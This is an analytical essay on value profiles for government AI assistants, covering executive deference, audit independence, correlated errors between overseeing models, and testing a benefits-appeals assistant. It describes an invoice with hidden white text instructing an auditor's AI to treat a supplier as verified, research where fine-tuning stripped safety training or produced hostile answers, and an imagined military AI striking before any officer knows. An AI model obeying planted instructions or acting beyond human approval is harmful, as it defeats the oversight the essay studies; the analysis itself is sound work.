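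Other parts of the order also reduce regulators' independence. Regulators must submit significant regulations to the White House for review, and their heads must accept performance standards from the president's budget director. The director may also adjust how their money is released, and may even prohibit spending on particular projects, as long as this is consistent with law. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

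Parliamentary governments can reach a similar position without an order. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts automatically by averaging people's annual income over the year, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might not comply with the legislation. Blycha and colleagues cite the royal commission's 2023 report to show how automated decisions without adequate legal control can do widespread harm. An assistant that followed the department's official legal position would have continued to issue the debts.

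A better rule would tell the assistant whose reading of the law it is applying. Where a court has ruled, the assistant would follow the court. Where only the executive's lawyers have given a view, it could act on that view but should label it as theirs and mention any serious argument against it. The attorney general's opinion would still apply to the nine towns, but the official who signed the hold would know that no court had endorsed it.

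### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

Executive Order 14215 governs how officials interpret the law, and *Trump v. Slaughter* determines whether agency heads who resist can keep their jobs. The majority classed the FTC's rule-making, in-house hearings and lawsuits as executive powers, so the president can probably also remove the heads of agencies with similar powers at will. Congress has created more than two dozen multi-member agencies with protections against dismissal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*.

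Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but was uneasy that the president can now effectively use the broad legislative and judicial powers Congress gave these agencies when it believed the president could not control them. Justice Sotomayor went further, writing in her dissent that the decision turns the president's duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies*, 2026).

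That is an overstatement if taken literally, since the majority decided who may dismiss a commissioner and did not hold that a president may order one to break a statute. But a commissioner is less likely to refuse such an order if she can lose her job for it.

Agencies can still differ in what their statutes require of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could, for example, require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. A statute that fixed how an agency's AI must present evidence would look rather like such a procedure, though no court has considered one. The president could veto such a statute, and Gorsuch expects the veto to be an obstacle to any attempt to take back the agencies'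 powers.

Bodies without executive power have the best remaining claim to independence. The majority contrasted the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which it suggested might merely assist Congress. The Federal Reserve is a special case because of its history. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused to let the president dismiss Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service describes that ruling as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal, while *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes it as a narrow finding that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

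### Why one executive profile would not be enough

Even if every agency accepted the same president and the same attorney general's opinions, their work would call for different mixtures of deference.

A prosecutor should defer to elected leaders on priorities, such as whether to spend more effort on fraud or on drugs, but hardly at all on whether to charge a particular person, which the evidence and the statute should decide. American prosecutors must also give the defence evidence that favours the accused, so their AI assistant has to look for material that hurts the prosecution's case. A version of the party-swap test would suit this assistant, using two copies of a case file that differ only in whether the suspect supports or opposes the president.

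A statistical office needs an assistant that is close to the opposite of TrumpGPT. Governments may reasonably decide what to count, but they should not change the results or delay unfavorable ones. In 2010, Canada's government replaced the compulsory long census form with a voluntary survey, which was arguably a policy choice. Whether the survey was an adequate substitute was a question of method, and the chief statistician resigned over the suggestion that it could be. The office's assistant should take instructions about topics from ministers and instructions about methods only from statisticians.

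Like the legislative chamber's system, a safety regulator's assistant has to keep facts separate from value choices, but it has to do so within a single decision. Suppose engineers estimate that the river town's barrier has a 30% chance of failing this winter. If a minister decides to accept that risk, within any limits the statute sets, the file should still record the 30% estimate.

An army depends most on obedience to superiors, often at speed, so its profile needs a narrow and very dependable set of refusals. German law, for instance, forbids soldiers to obey an order that would involve committing a crime. In an experiment that Hernandez Delgado cites, researchers gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90%, and the best refused over 98%.

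Those requests were openly illegal, but a real order to strike a building usually looks lawful. Whether it is lawful depends on who is inside, which the system may not know. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI that responds to a foreign intrusion into the power grid by launching a counterattack and completing it within about three minutes, before any officer hears of it. At that speed, the system could rely only on rules that someone approved beforehand, so an army's profile has to specify what the system may do when no superior is available to ask. Limits on military use were also at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

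These differences can occur within a single department. The US Labor Department contains workplace safety inspectors, a statistical bureau and administrative law judges, so a single profile for the whole department would be wrong for at least two of the three.

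## Scepticism: a profile for audit bodies

Auditing requires an attitude that auditors call professional scepticism. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards auditors use in many countries, defines it as a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of evidence. A system that distrusts everything could meet this definition, but it would not meet the American government's auditing standards. Under GAO's *Professional Judgment*, auditors assume that management is "neither dishonest nor of unquestioned honesty".

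Staff could test whether a system is sceptical or hostile by giving it two versions of the same file. In the housing-benefit case, the ministry claims that the man's form never arrived. In one version, the mail log for February and March is complete and shows no form from him. In the other, nine days are missing from the log. A credulous system would accept the ministry's account both times, and a hostile one would challenge it both times. A sceptical system would accept it when the log is complete and query the missing days when it is not.

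Scepticism also differs from impartiality, though an auditor needs both. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* treats impartiality as part of objectivity, together with intellectual honesty and freedom from conflicts of interest. A judge's assistant works from what the parties have filed and shouldn't look for evidence to help one of them. An auditor's assistant should look for evidence, mostly against the audited body's account, because that body has already supplied the evidence in its favour.

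*Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), by IAASB staff, explains the board's recently revised fraud standard, which takes effect for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The standard will require auditors to design their checks without favouring evidence that supports management or avoiding evidence that contradicts it. This rule guards only against bias in management's favour, so a profile based on it alone could easily be too suspicious.

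The IAASB also removed from the standard a reference to the auditor's past experience of management's honesty, because it wants auditors to start each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". An AI system that remembers five clean audits would start the sixth already trusting management. But last year's findings help in deciding where to look. The profile could therefore let the system keep findings, such as a batch of duplicate payments, and discard its judgements about people.

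The IAASB also removed a sentence that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to doubt them. The staff considered it unnecessary because the IAASB's general standard has the same sentence, so an auditor's duty has hardly changed. The American rules keep the sentence too. But accepting documents as genuine seems a poor default for an AI system, because software can easily check every invoice number against a supplier's register, which is impractical for a person with a million invoices.

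Another revised standard requires auditors to consider whether management's judgements, though reasonable one by one, are biased taken together. Software should be good at detecting this. Suppose a ministry makes twenty reasonable estimates, and all of them make its budget look better. If the estimates were independent and equally likely to make the budget look better or worse, that would happen about once in a million.

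### Independence rules and the auditor's AI

The main rules on auditors' independence come from INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices. Its congress adopted the Lima Declaration in 1977 and the Mexico Declaration in 2007. The current texts are *The Lima Declaration* (2019) and the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), where SAI stands for supreme audit institution. The Mexico Declaration describes an ideal that, according to its preamble, no audit office fully meets.

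Both declarations call for access to records, and the Mexico Declaration adds that this access should be direct and unfettered. If the ministry exports files for the auditor's system, or its own AI answers the auditor's questions, the auditor sees only what the ministry or its AI has selected. Direct access would let the auditor's system read the payment ledger and the mail log itself.

Audit offices should also be free from direction by the executive or the legislature in choosing, planning, conducting and reporting their audits. A ministry therefore can't administer its auditor's assistant, since an administrator's standing instructions can override the user's. The audited body also wrote most of what the auditor's system reads, and a language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction in white text to treat the supplier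 as verified. The profile should set a limit that the assistant treats audited records as evidence and never as instructions, and the audit office should plant such text in test files to see whether the limit holds.

The Mexico Declaration leaves the content and timing of reports to the audit office, which may publish them after formal delivery. A report on a ministry's AI system may need to quote the system's prompt or answers, so a confidentiality clause in the ministry's contract with its vendor could restrict what the office publishes. The Lima Declaration requires auditors to give due consideration to the audited body's views. An assistant that drafts reports should therefore include the ministry's reply, but the ministry shouldn't be able to edit the finding. The executive also should not control the audit office's access to resources, including the licence and computing power for its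 AI system.

INTOSAI's rules also limit what the auditor's system should do, because audit offices must stay out of the management of the bodies they audit. The Lima Declaration notes that auditing a payment before it is made, rather than afterwards, prevents damage but creates too much work and blurs responsibility. AI removes much of that work, because a system could check every payment before it goes out, but responsibility would still be blurred. If the auditor's system had cleared a payment, the ministry could blame the auditor, who would later be auditing its own decision. The profile should probably let the system raise questions but not approve anything.

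*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that audits come too late, because officials have already fixed a system's objectives and tradeoffs by the time results are visible. An audit office can partly answer this objection by auditing the objectives. The 1977 Lima Declaration already called for audits of "electronic data processing facilities", including how a public body plans them and prevents their misuse. But under the Mexico Declaration, audit offices normally examine how bodies carry out a policy, not the policy itself. An auditor could report that a benefits system gives up accuracy for speed, and describe the effects, while ministers and the legislature decide whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

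### When both systems share a base model

Suppose a ministry's AI system screens payments and an auditor's system then checks the ones that got through. If both run on the same base model, the auditor's system may miss the same improper payments.

Of all the payments the ministry is about to make, 10,000 are improper, and each system misses 10% of them. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss 10% of 10%, which is 100 payments. If they are related, let ρ be the correlation between them, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both systems miss exactly the same payments. The number that nobody detects is

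10,000 × (0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9) = 100 + 900ρ.

A correlation of 0.5 leaves 550 payments undetected, more than five times as many as independent systems would.

| | Auditor's system catches | Auditor's system misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ministry's system catches** | 8,550 | 450 |
| **Ministry's system misses** | 450 | 550 |

The auditor's system still misses only 10% of improper payments overall, but it misses 55% of the 1,000 that the ministry's system let through, which are the ones the audit exists to find. An audit office should therefore test its system on improper payments that the ministry's system has already passed, such as those uncovered by tip-offs. If it tested on a representative sample of improper payments, it would measure a 10% miss rate and might be satisfied.

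*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how alike models' mistakes are. In the table, the two systems are both right or both wrong about 9,100 of the 10,000 payments, or 91%. Two systems with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would match 82% of the time. The excess over 82%, as a share of the largest possible excess, is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper refines this basic measure by using the probabilities that models assign to each answer and by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

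Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The relationship remained significant for every judge after they controlled for accuracy, which matters because better models might both resemble the judges more and deserve higher scores. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

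Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of far more models, with 349 answering about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and 71 answering about 14,000 on another. When two models on the second leaderboard both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On the first leaderboard, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more of their errors. The 60% figure can't replace ρ in the payments formula, because it measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

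Buying from a different company may therefore not be enough. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when comparing only models from different developers. But both studies tested models that are now old, and they used exam questions, which are unlike payment files.

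The 2026 evidence on whether newer models make the same errors is mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research on other questions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check completed work against a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

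The two findings probably differ because the tasks do. Forecasters who rely on the same public information all miss the same surprising event, while someone checking finished work already has the evidence. Checking payments looks more like checking finished work, so an auditor has some reason to expect that another company's model would help.

### A different profile on the same model

If the audit office can't choose a different base model because it must buy from the same approved vendor as the ministry, it could still give its system a sceptical profile. The profile's value depends on how far it lowers the correlation between the two systems.

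*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) comes closest to testing this. One copy of GPT-5.5 was instructed to be a sceptic that looked for contradictions and incomplete evidence, another to be an advocate that accepted reasonable support, and a third to be a subject expert. In 1,950 examples from six collections, each copy judged whether the evidence supported a claim. The correlation between the sceptic's errors and the advocate's was 0.52 overall, ranging from 0.29 to 0.98 across the collections.

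In the payments formula, these correlations would leave about 360, 980 and 560 payments undetected. These figures are only illustrative, because Ji counted wrongly rejected claims as errors along with wrongly accepted ones. The copies also read one another's arguments before their final verdicts, which may have made their errors more alike than those of two systems that never communicate. Still, a sceptical profile can help a lot or almost not at all, and the audit office would have to test it on its own payments to find out which.

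Better instructions did not remove the shared errors. Ji used automated rewriting to improve the three sets of instructions and tried seven alternatives on 120 new examples. The best raised accuracy from 53% to 59%, a gain that could be due to chance given how many versions Ji tried. The answers to 49 of the 120 examples were wrong under every version.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) suggests that adding a review by a different model finds more errors than repeating a review with the same one. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by a fresh session of Opus plus one by another company's model found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 43%. The combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so its advantage may come more from that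 model's skill than from using a different model. A cheap outside model did no better than Opus. Song is the paper's only author and could not verify the original records of the same-model reviews, so the numbers need confirmation.

If an audit office must share a base model with the ministry it audits, how it presents the work to the model may still affect which errors it catches. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else. The paper also describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and just confirmed them. The auditor's system should therefore assess each payment before it sees what the ministry's system concluded.

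### False alarms

Critics can reasonably object that a sceptical system will overwhelm auditors with false alarms. Ji's results support this objection, since 40 of the 49 persistent errors were sound claims that the panel rejected. In *MARS* (2025), reviewers with aggressive instructions often criticised correct answers, which led to wrong corrections, and giving reviewers different personas barely helped. In another of Song's experiments, asking a model to review the same work again raised false positives by 62%, and the model found no more errors.

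The 10,000 improper payments might be among a million payments in total. If the ministry's system blocks 9,000 of the improper payments and no proper ones, the auditor's system receives 990,000 proper payments and 1,000 improper ones. The table compares three versions of the auditor's system, using invented rates.

| Auditor's system | Improper payments found, of 1,000 | Proper payments flagged | Flags per improper payment found |
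|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.5 with the ministry's system, flags 2% of proper payments | 450 | 19,800 | 45 |
| The same model with a more sceptical profile, flags 6% | 600 | 59,400 | 100 |
| Errors unrelated to the ministry's system, flags 2% | 900 | 19,800 | 23 |

The more sceptical profile finds 150 more improper payments but raises 39,600 more false alarms, or 264 for each extra improper payment found. If an auditor needs ten minutes to clear a flag, that is 44 hours of work for each one. This would be worthwhile for a construction contract but not for a benefit payment of a few hundred dollars, so the profile should set the degree of scepticism by the size of the payment. Reducing the shared errors works better, because it doubles the number of improper payments found without adding false alarms.

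An audit body's choice of model also affects how sceptical its AI is, even before anyone writes a profile. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that GPT-5.4 was a strict checker of code and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

Auditors need not check every flag. Under the Lima Declaration, they are expected to rely on samples large enough to judge the quality of financial management. The sample should include payments that neither system flagged, since nothing else would reveal the improper payments that both miss. But this is a slow way to find them. In the first row of the table, 550 improper payments remain among about 970,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged payments would contain five or six improper ones on average.

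### What auditors use now, and what they can see

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts uses a program called Alice to scan public tender notices for signs of irregularity. In 2023 it introduced ChatTCU, a staff assistant built on OpenAI's models. If a Brazilian ministry also buys from OpenAI, the auditor and the ministry may well share a base model. However, an assistant that helps staff with documents is less exposed to the problem than a system that screens payments.

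Other audit offices have mostly examined the government's systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed nine algorithms in 2022, and six failed its basic requirements, which exposed the government to risks such as bias and unauthorised access. In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed public bodies for a 2024 report, and 37% of the 87 that replied had deployed AI. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office published a framework for auditing federal AI systems in 2021.

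Auditors have broad legal rights of access, but these date from when records were kept on paper. British law entitles the head of the National Audit Office to the documents he reasonably requires. American law lets the Government Accountability Office inspect agencies' records and sue an agency that refuses. Inspectors general, who audit American departments from inside, have a statutory right to their department's records. They resemble the internal auditors described in the Lima Declaration, who answer to the head of the department but should be as independent as the constitution allows.

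Audit bodies' right of access to records has already depended on who interprets it. In 2015 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Justice Department's inspector general was not entitled to certain records, including some from grand juries and wiretaps. Congress strengthened the right of access in 2016.

An auditor's right to documents probably covers the system prompt and logs of a ministry's AI system, if the ministry has them. It is less likely to cover the model's weights, which the vendor usually holds, and it doesn't clearly entitle the auditor to use the system. To find out which improper payments the system misses, the auditor has to run thousands of test payments through the version in use. That requires an account on the system or a copy of it, and a record of when the ministry or its vendor changed it.

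## Turning a duty into a written, trained and tested profile

Hearing officers who decide benefits appeals inside a ministry do a judge's work for an executive employer, so a profile for their AI assistant has to combine impartiality with lawful deference. Its drafters would choose source texts, write clauses, rank them and test them on cases where they conflict. They would then choose which layer of the system will contain the profile, instruct or train the model, run acceptance tests (which a system must pass before the buyer takes delivery, and again after each change) and record who approved the result. Every step includes at least one political choice, one that reasonable people with different interests would make differently.

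American administrative law judges are the best-known officials of this kind, and the Social Security Administration alone employs roughly a thousand. They must apply the agency's regulations and published rulings, including those they think mistaken, but the agency may not tell them how to decide a particular case. In *Nash v. Bowen* (1989), a federal appeals court accepted reasonable production goals for these judges. It also said that coercing them into rejecting more claims would clearly infringe their independence, though it found no proof that the agency had done so. By statute, an agency can dismiss them only if the Merit Systems Protection Board finds good cause. In 2025 the Justice Department said it would no longer defend that protection in court, and the Board's independence has been in doubt since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

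Britain moved most benefits appeals from departments to independent tribunals under a 2007 act. In Britain, a profile like the one below would therefore suit only the earlier stage, when a department reconsiders its own decision.

### Sources and clauses

Suppose the Ministry of Housing has an appeals office, and the man whose form went missing appeals to it. The office bases its profile on the benefits statute and regulations, the court rulings on them, the officers' oath and code of conduct, and the ministry's published guidance. It leaves out the minister's speeches and the ministry's targets. Including the guidance is a political choice, because it gives the ministry influence over every appeal against itself, while leaving it out means unelected officers may ignore lawful policy.

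An assistant cannot work out from an oath to act "without fear or favour" where to put the note about the mail-room backlog. OpenAI says similarly of its own drafting that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. It considers a rule useful if one reader can write an answer to a realistic request and another can recognise that answer as clearly inside or outside the rule. It also adds short examples of good and bad answers near the boundary. A public body could copy this structure, or even the text, because OpenAI has released a version of the Model Spec into the public domain.

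The office's first draft has five clauses:

1. Apply the statute and regulations as the courts have interpreted them, and then the ministry's published guidance. Name the source of each rule.
2. Give a statement of fact from the ministry the same weight as the same statement, with the same support, from a claimant.
3. Mention near the top every document in the file that could change the result, even if neither side has raised it.
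4. Disregard approval targets, budget figures and the ministry's unpublished views on the case. If the file contains any, tell the officer.
5. Apply a valid rule even if the result is harsh. Put any criticism of the rule in a separate note, and do not adjust the facts to avoid it.

Clauses 1 and 5 express deference, and the others express impartiality. The last phrase of clause 3 is a political choice about how much help claimants should get. It fits American Social Security hearings, where the judge must develop the arguments for and against the claim. In a court that leaves each side to make its own case, the ministry could fairly object to it.

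The office also has to decide how rigid the clauses are. Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons to a model so that the model can apply them to new situations, and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters. It grants that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but says they can produce bad results in situations nobody anticipated. A public body has more reason than a company to favour fixed rules, since a claimant who suspects unfair treatment must be able to point to a breach. The office therefore makes clauses 3 and 4 limits that no user can switch off, and attaches a short explanation to the other clauses.

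### Ranking the clauses on a hard case

The office at first ranks the remaining clauses in numerical order, with the law first. Then it writes a conflict case. In January the ministry issued guidance making its mail log conclusive evidence of whether a form arrived. The statute requires officers to decide on all the evidence. The log shows no form from the man, and the file contains the note about the backlog. An officer asks the assistant to draft a decision dismissing the appeal under the January guidance.

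Everyone in the office agrees that a draft omitting the note breaches clause 3, but they disagree about the other two likely answers. One mentions the note but dismisses the appeal because the guidance makes the log conclusive, which follows clause 1. The other disregards the guidance and weighs the note against the log, which follows clause 2. So the profile has failed OpenAI's test, and the office has to rewrite it.

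A conclusive log is cheap, treats all claimants alike and stops people from claiming they posted forms they never filled in. But it lets one party to the appeal decide the disputed fact in advance. The office adds a sentence to clause 1: "Guidance may explain what a rule means, but it cannot settle what happened in a case unless the statute or a regulation allows it." The ministry can still make the log conclusive by regulation, but it has to do so publicly, and a court can review the regulation.

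Under the revised profile, the assistant drafts the dismissal, because the decision belongs to the officer. It describes the log and the note, and leaves a marked gap where the officer must explain why the log outweighs the note. It also warns that the guidance can't supply that explanation. The office saves this answer as an example, along with the two rejected ones.

### How well models follow written specifications

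Zhang and his co-authors ran a much larger version of this exercise on the documents that AI companies write. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models express in ordinary use. They had AI models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair, and analysed the answers of 12 models from four companies to more than 300,000 such requests. For each request, another model scored every answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The measure of disagreement on a request x is

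D(x) = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the first and second value. If half the models score 1 on a value and half score 4, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold the researchers used for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Disagreement among the models was a good guide to faults in the text. Five of the models came from OpenAI and should all follow its Model Spec. All five breached it on 0.7% of the requests where they largely agreed, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may conflict. For example, the instruction to assume that users have good intentions conflicted with safety restrictions when a request could have served either research or harm.

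The appeals office could use the same method at low cost. It could give its draft profile to several models, run a few thousand closed appeals through each, and check the profile for ambiguity wherever their answers differ. It would probably have found the problem with the January guidance this way, though its staff would still have had to choose the fix.

Zhang and colleagues also had three models judge whether answers complied with the Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one that contained nothing false. One judge accepted it, while another found it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. An appeals profile that required only accuracy would have the same gap, because a summary that left out the mail-room note would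 also contain nothing false.

Estimates of overall compliance have risen, though the tests differ. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against published specifications. The best Anthropic model scored 84% on Anthropic's document and the best OpenAI model scored 79% on OpenAI's, with lower scores on some important points, such as avoiding political manipulation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

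Guo and Wolfe, who published the test on OpenAI's research blog, caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts are short, everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. They cover 225 clauses with fewer than three prompts for each, and a model that breaks a clause 40% of the time would still pass all three prompts about one time in five. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher scores to answers from similar models, so its small lead over GPT-5.4 may partly reflect the choice of grader.

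An overall figure of 87% would also be poor for an appeals office. Even if each of the five clauses held 97% of the time and the failures were unrelated, about 14% of appeals would involve at least one breach.

These scores measure how well models follow their developers' documents, and a public body's profile is subordinate to one of those documents. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Claude's constitution generally gives Anthropic's interests precedence over those of operators and users. The documents also differ. According to *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026), OpenAI's requires a model always to follow its commands, while Anthropic's allows for cases in which Claude finds part of the constitution unethical. A Claude model might therefore resist clause 5, on harsh results, somewhat more often than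 an OpenAI model, but this would need testing.

### Instructions or training

The office can put the profile in the system prompt or train it into the model's weights. This technical choice also determines who can later change the profile, because a prompt is far easier to edit than weights.

Neither method makes values permanent. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that instructed roles faded over 30 turns of conversation, at least in two small models. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that trained behaviour can also weaken over very long sessions. But McMullan and Frazier quote Anthropic's report that the benefits of training on its constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. This is the company's own account, and it concerns Anthropic's own later training. Fine-tuning by others can undo much of a model's training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues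 removed most of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, and found that even harmless training data weakened it somewhat.

None of these studies tested the same clauses both as instructions and through training, so they don't show which method lasts longer. The office could run that comparison on its closed appeals.

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. On a chosen set of such questions it did so about a fifth of the time, while the original model practically never did. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests gave a legitimate reason for the flawed code, such as a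 class on computer security. OpenAI researchers later found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect.

Models have improved since GPT-4o, and the appeals office would not train its assistant on sabotage. But the experiment suggests that a model can learn from examples both how to do a task and what sort of person would write them. An assistant trained on thousands of curt dismissals might learn to apply rules strictly, or it might learn that claimants don't matter. Including the reasons for each decision should help.

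The choice of training examples is political too. The obvious source is the office's past decisions, but if its officers were under pressure to reject claims for some of those years, the assistant would learn from decisions made under that pressure, and the profile would not mention it. Claimants' representatives and the ministry could each strike out examples they consider unfair before training starts.

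Written instructions seem a better starting point than fine-tuning for this office. The assistant can handle each appeal in a new session with the profile at the top, which limits how much the instructions' influence fades and prevents one claimant's details from reaching another's file. When the vendor retires a model, staff can move the instructions to a new one, but they would have to redo any fine-tuning. If the assistant keeps failing the tests, the office can consider fine-tuning.

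### The government versions that exist

Some vendors already make special models for governments, and Claude Gov is the best documented. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models refuse less often when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, know more of the languages that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Anthropic says that they went through the same safety testing as its other models.

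*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which Anthropic filed in March against the Pentagon and other agencies, gives more detail. It mentions a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks and says that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse work on military operations or threat analysis that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians. Anthropic had an interest in appearing accommodating, since it was suing over the claim that its restrictions made it a risk to the government, but the complaint matches what it had announced earlier.

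These changes concern knowledge and refusals. Anthropic does not claim that Claude Gov weighs evidence differently or defers to a particular institution, so it is a version for a type of customer, not a value profile for a branch of government. It is also unclear how far the constitution, which was written for mainline models, governs its behaviour. Anthropic says only that it will keep evaluating how its specialised models can best meet the document's core objectives. A public body that buys a special version should ask which parts of the constitution apply to it.

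The similarly named Claude for Government is a different product. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, it offers Anthropic's general model Fable 5.1 to agencies with strict security requirements. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms* describes differences in hosting and billing, and reports that an agency's administrators can restrict which models staff use. If the appeals office got this product through the ministry, the ministry's administrators could restrict the appeals officers' choice of models.

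Other changes affect only the rules for users, not the model. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified work with the Pentagon. That could mean new terms, looser filters or a retrained model, and a buyer should test for different side effects in each case.

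### Acceptance tests

The ministry is a party to every benefits appeal, so the office cannot use the party-swap test. It can reverse the facts instead. In one file, a claimant says he posted a form that the ministry says never arrived. In the other, the ministry says it posted a warning letter that the claimant says never arrived. When the evidence of posting is equally strong, the assistant should believe the sender equally often in both versions. The office would exclude cases in which the law treats the two kinds of document differently.

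The sample sizes and pass marks here are invented.

| Test | Clauses | Test files | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored letters | 2 | 400 pairs | Neither side gains more than 8 pairs net |
| One document that damages the ministry's case | 3 | 300 | The summary mentions it every time |
| A ministry message about the pending case | 4 | 300 | The assistant reports it every time, and the assessment stays the same |
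| A valid rule and a sympathetic claimant | 1 and 5 | 200 | The assistant applies the rule in at least 190 |
| Requests unrelated to benefits | None | 500 | At most 2 more seriously harmful answers than the base model gives |

The last test is for side effects of fine-tuning, and the office should run it on both the base model and the version with the profile. It should run the other tests at the start of a session and again after 30 requests, in case officers don't open a new session for each appeal.

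Setting the pass marks involves political choices about which mistakes are worse. An assistant that misses 1% of damaging documents would have a 5% chance of getting through 300 files without a miss, so the second test protects claimants well. But an excellent assistant that misses one document in a thousand would fail about a quarter of the time, and the ministry would pay for the delay. The fourth test allows ten errors because an officer can see that the draft doesn't apply a rule, but can't see a document that the summary omits. A finance ministry might object that wrongly paid benefits also cost money, and want a pass mark of 198 out of 200.

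A model is the cheapest way to grade thousands of answers, but its grading needs checking. For each prompt, Guo and Wolfe wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the automated grader gave the same verdict. The office could do the same, with a hearing officer, a ministry lawyer and a claimants' adviser labelling its samples. If the three can't agree, the clause needs rewriting before anyone tests a model on it. The grader should also run on a different base model from the assistant. The vendor should not see the test files in advance, because it could train the assistant to pass them.

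### Who should draft the profile

The appeals office knows the work, and its officers have seen forms go missing in ways no legislator would think of. An office that writes its own profile also keeps some control over its independence. Chan makes a related argument for "downstream specs", in which the organisations that deploy a model state how it should behave. He thinks they have more expertise and stronger incentives than the developer has to cover matters such as particular legal questions. But officers also have their own interests. They might prefer short summaries that let them close cases quickly, and the head of the office probably owes her job to the ministry.

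A developer knows how models respond to wording and can tell the office when a clause will not work. It also writes the document that ranks above the profile, so its advice is hard to avoid. But it sells to the ministry too, and it has no mandate to decide how much the state should help people who can't afford a lawyer. McMullan and Frazier observe that AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process and have no independent adjudicators.

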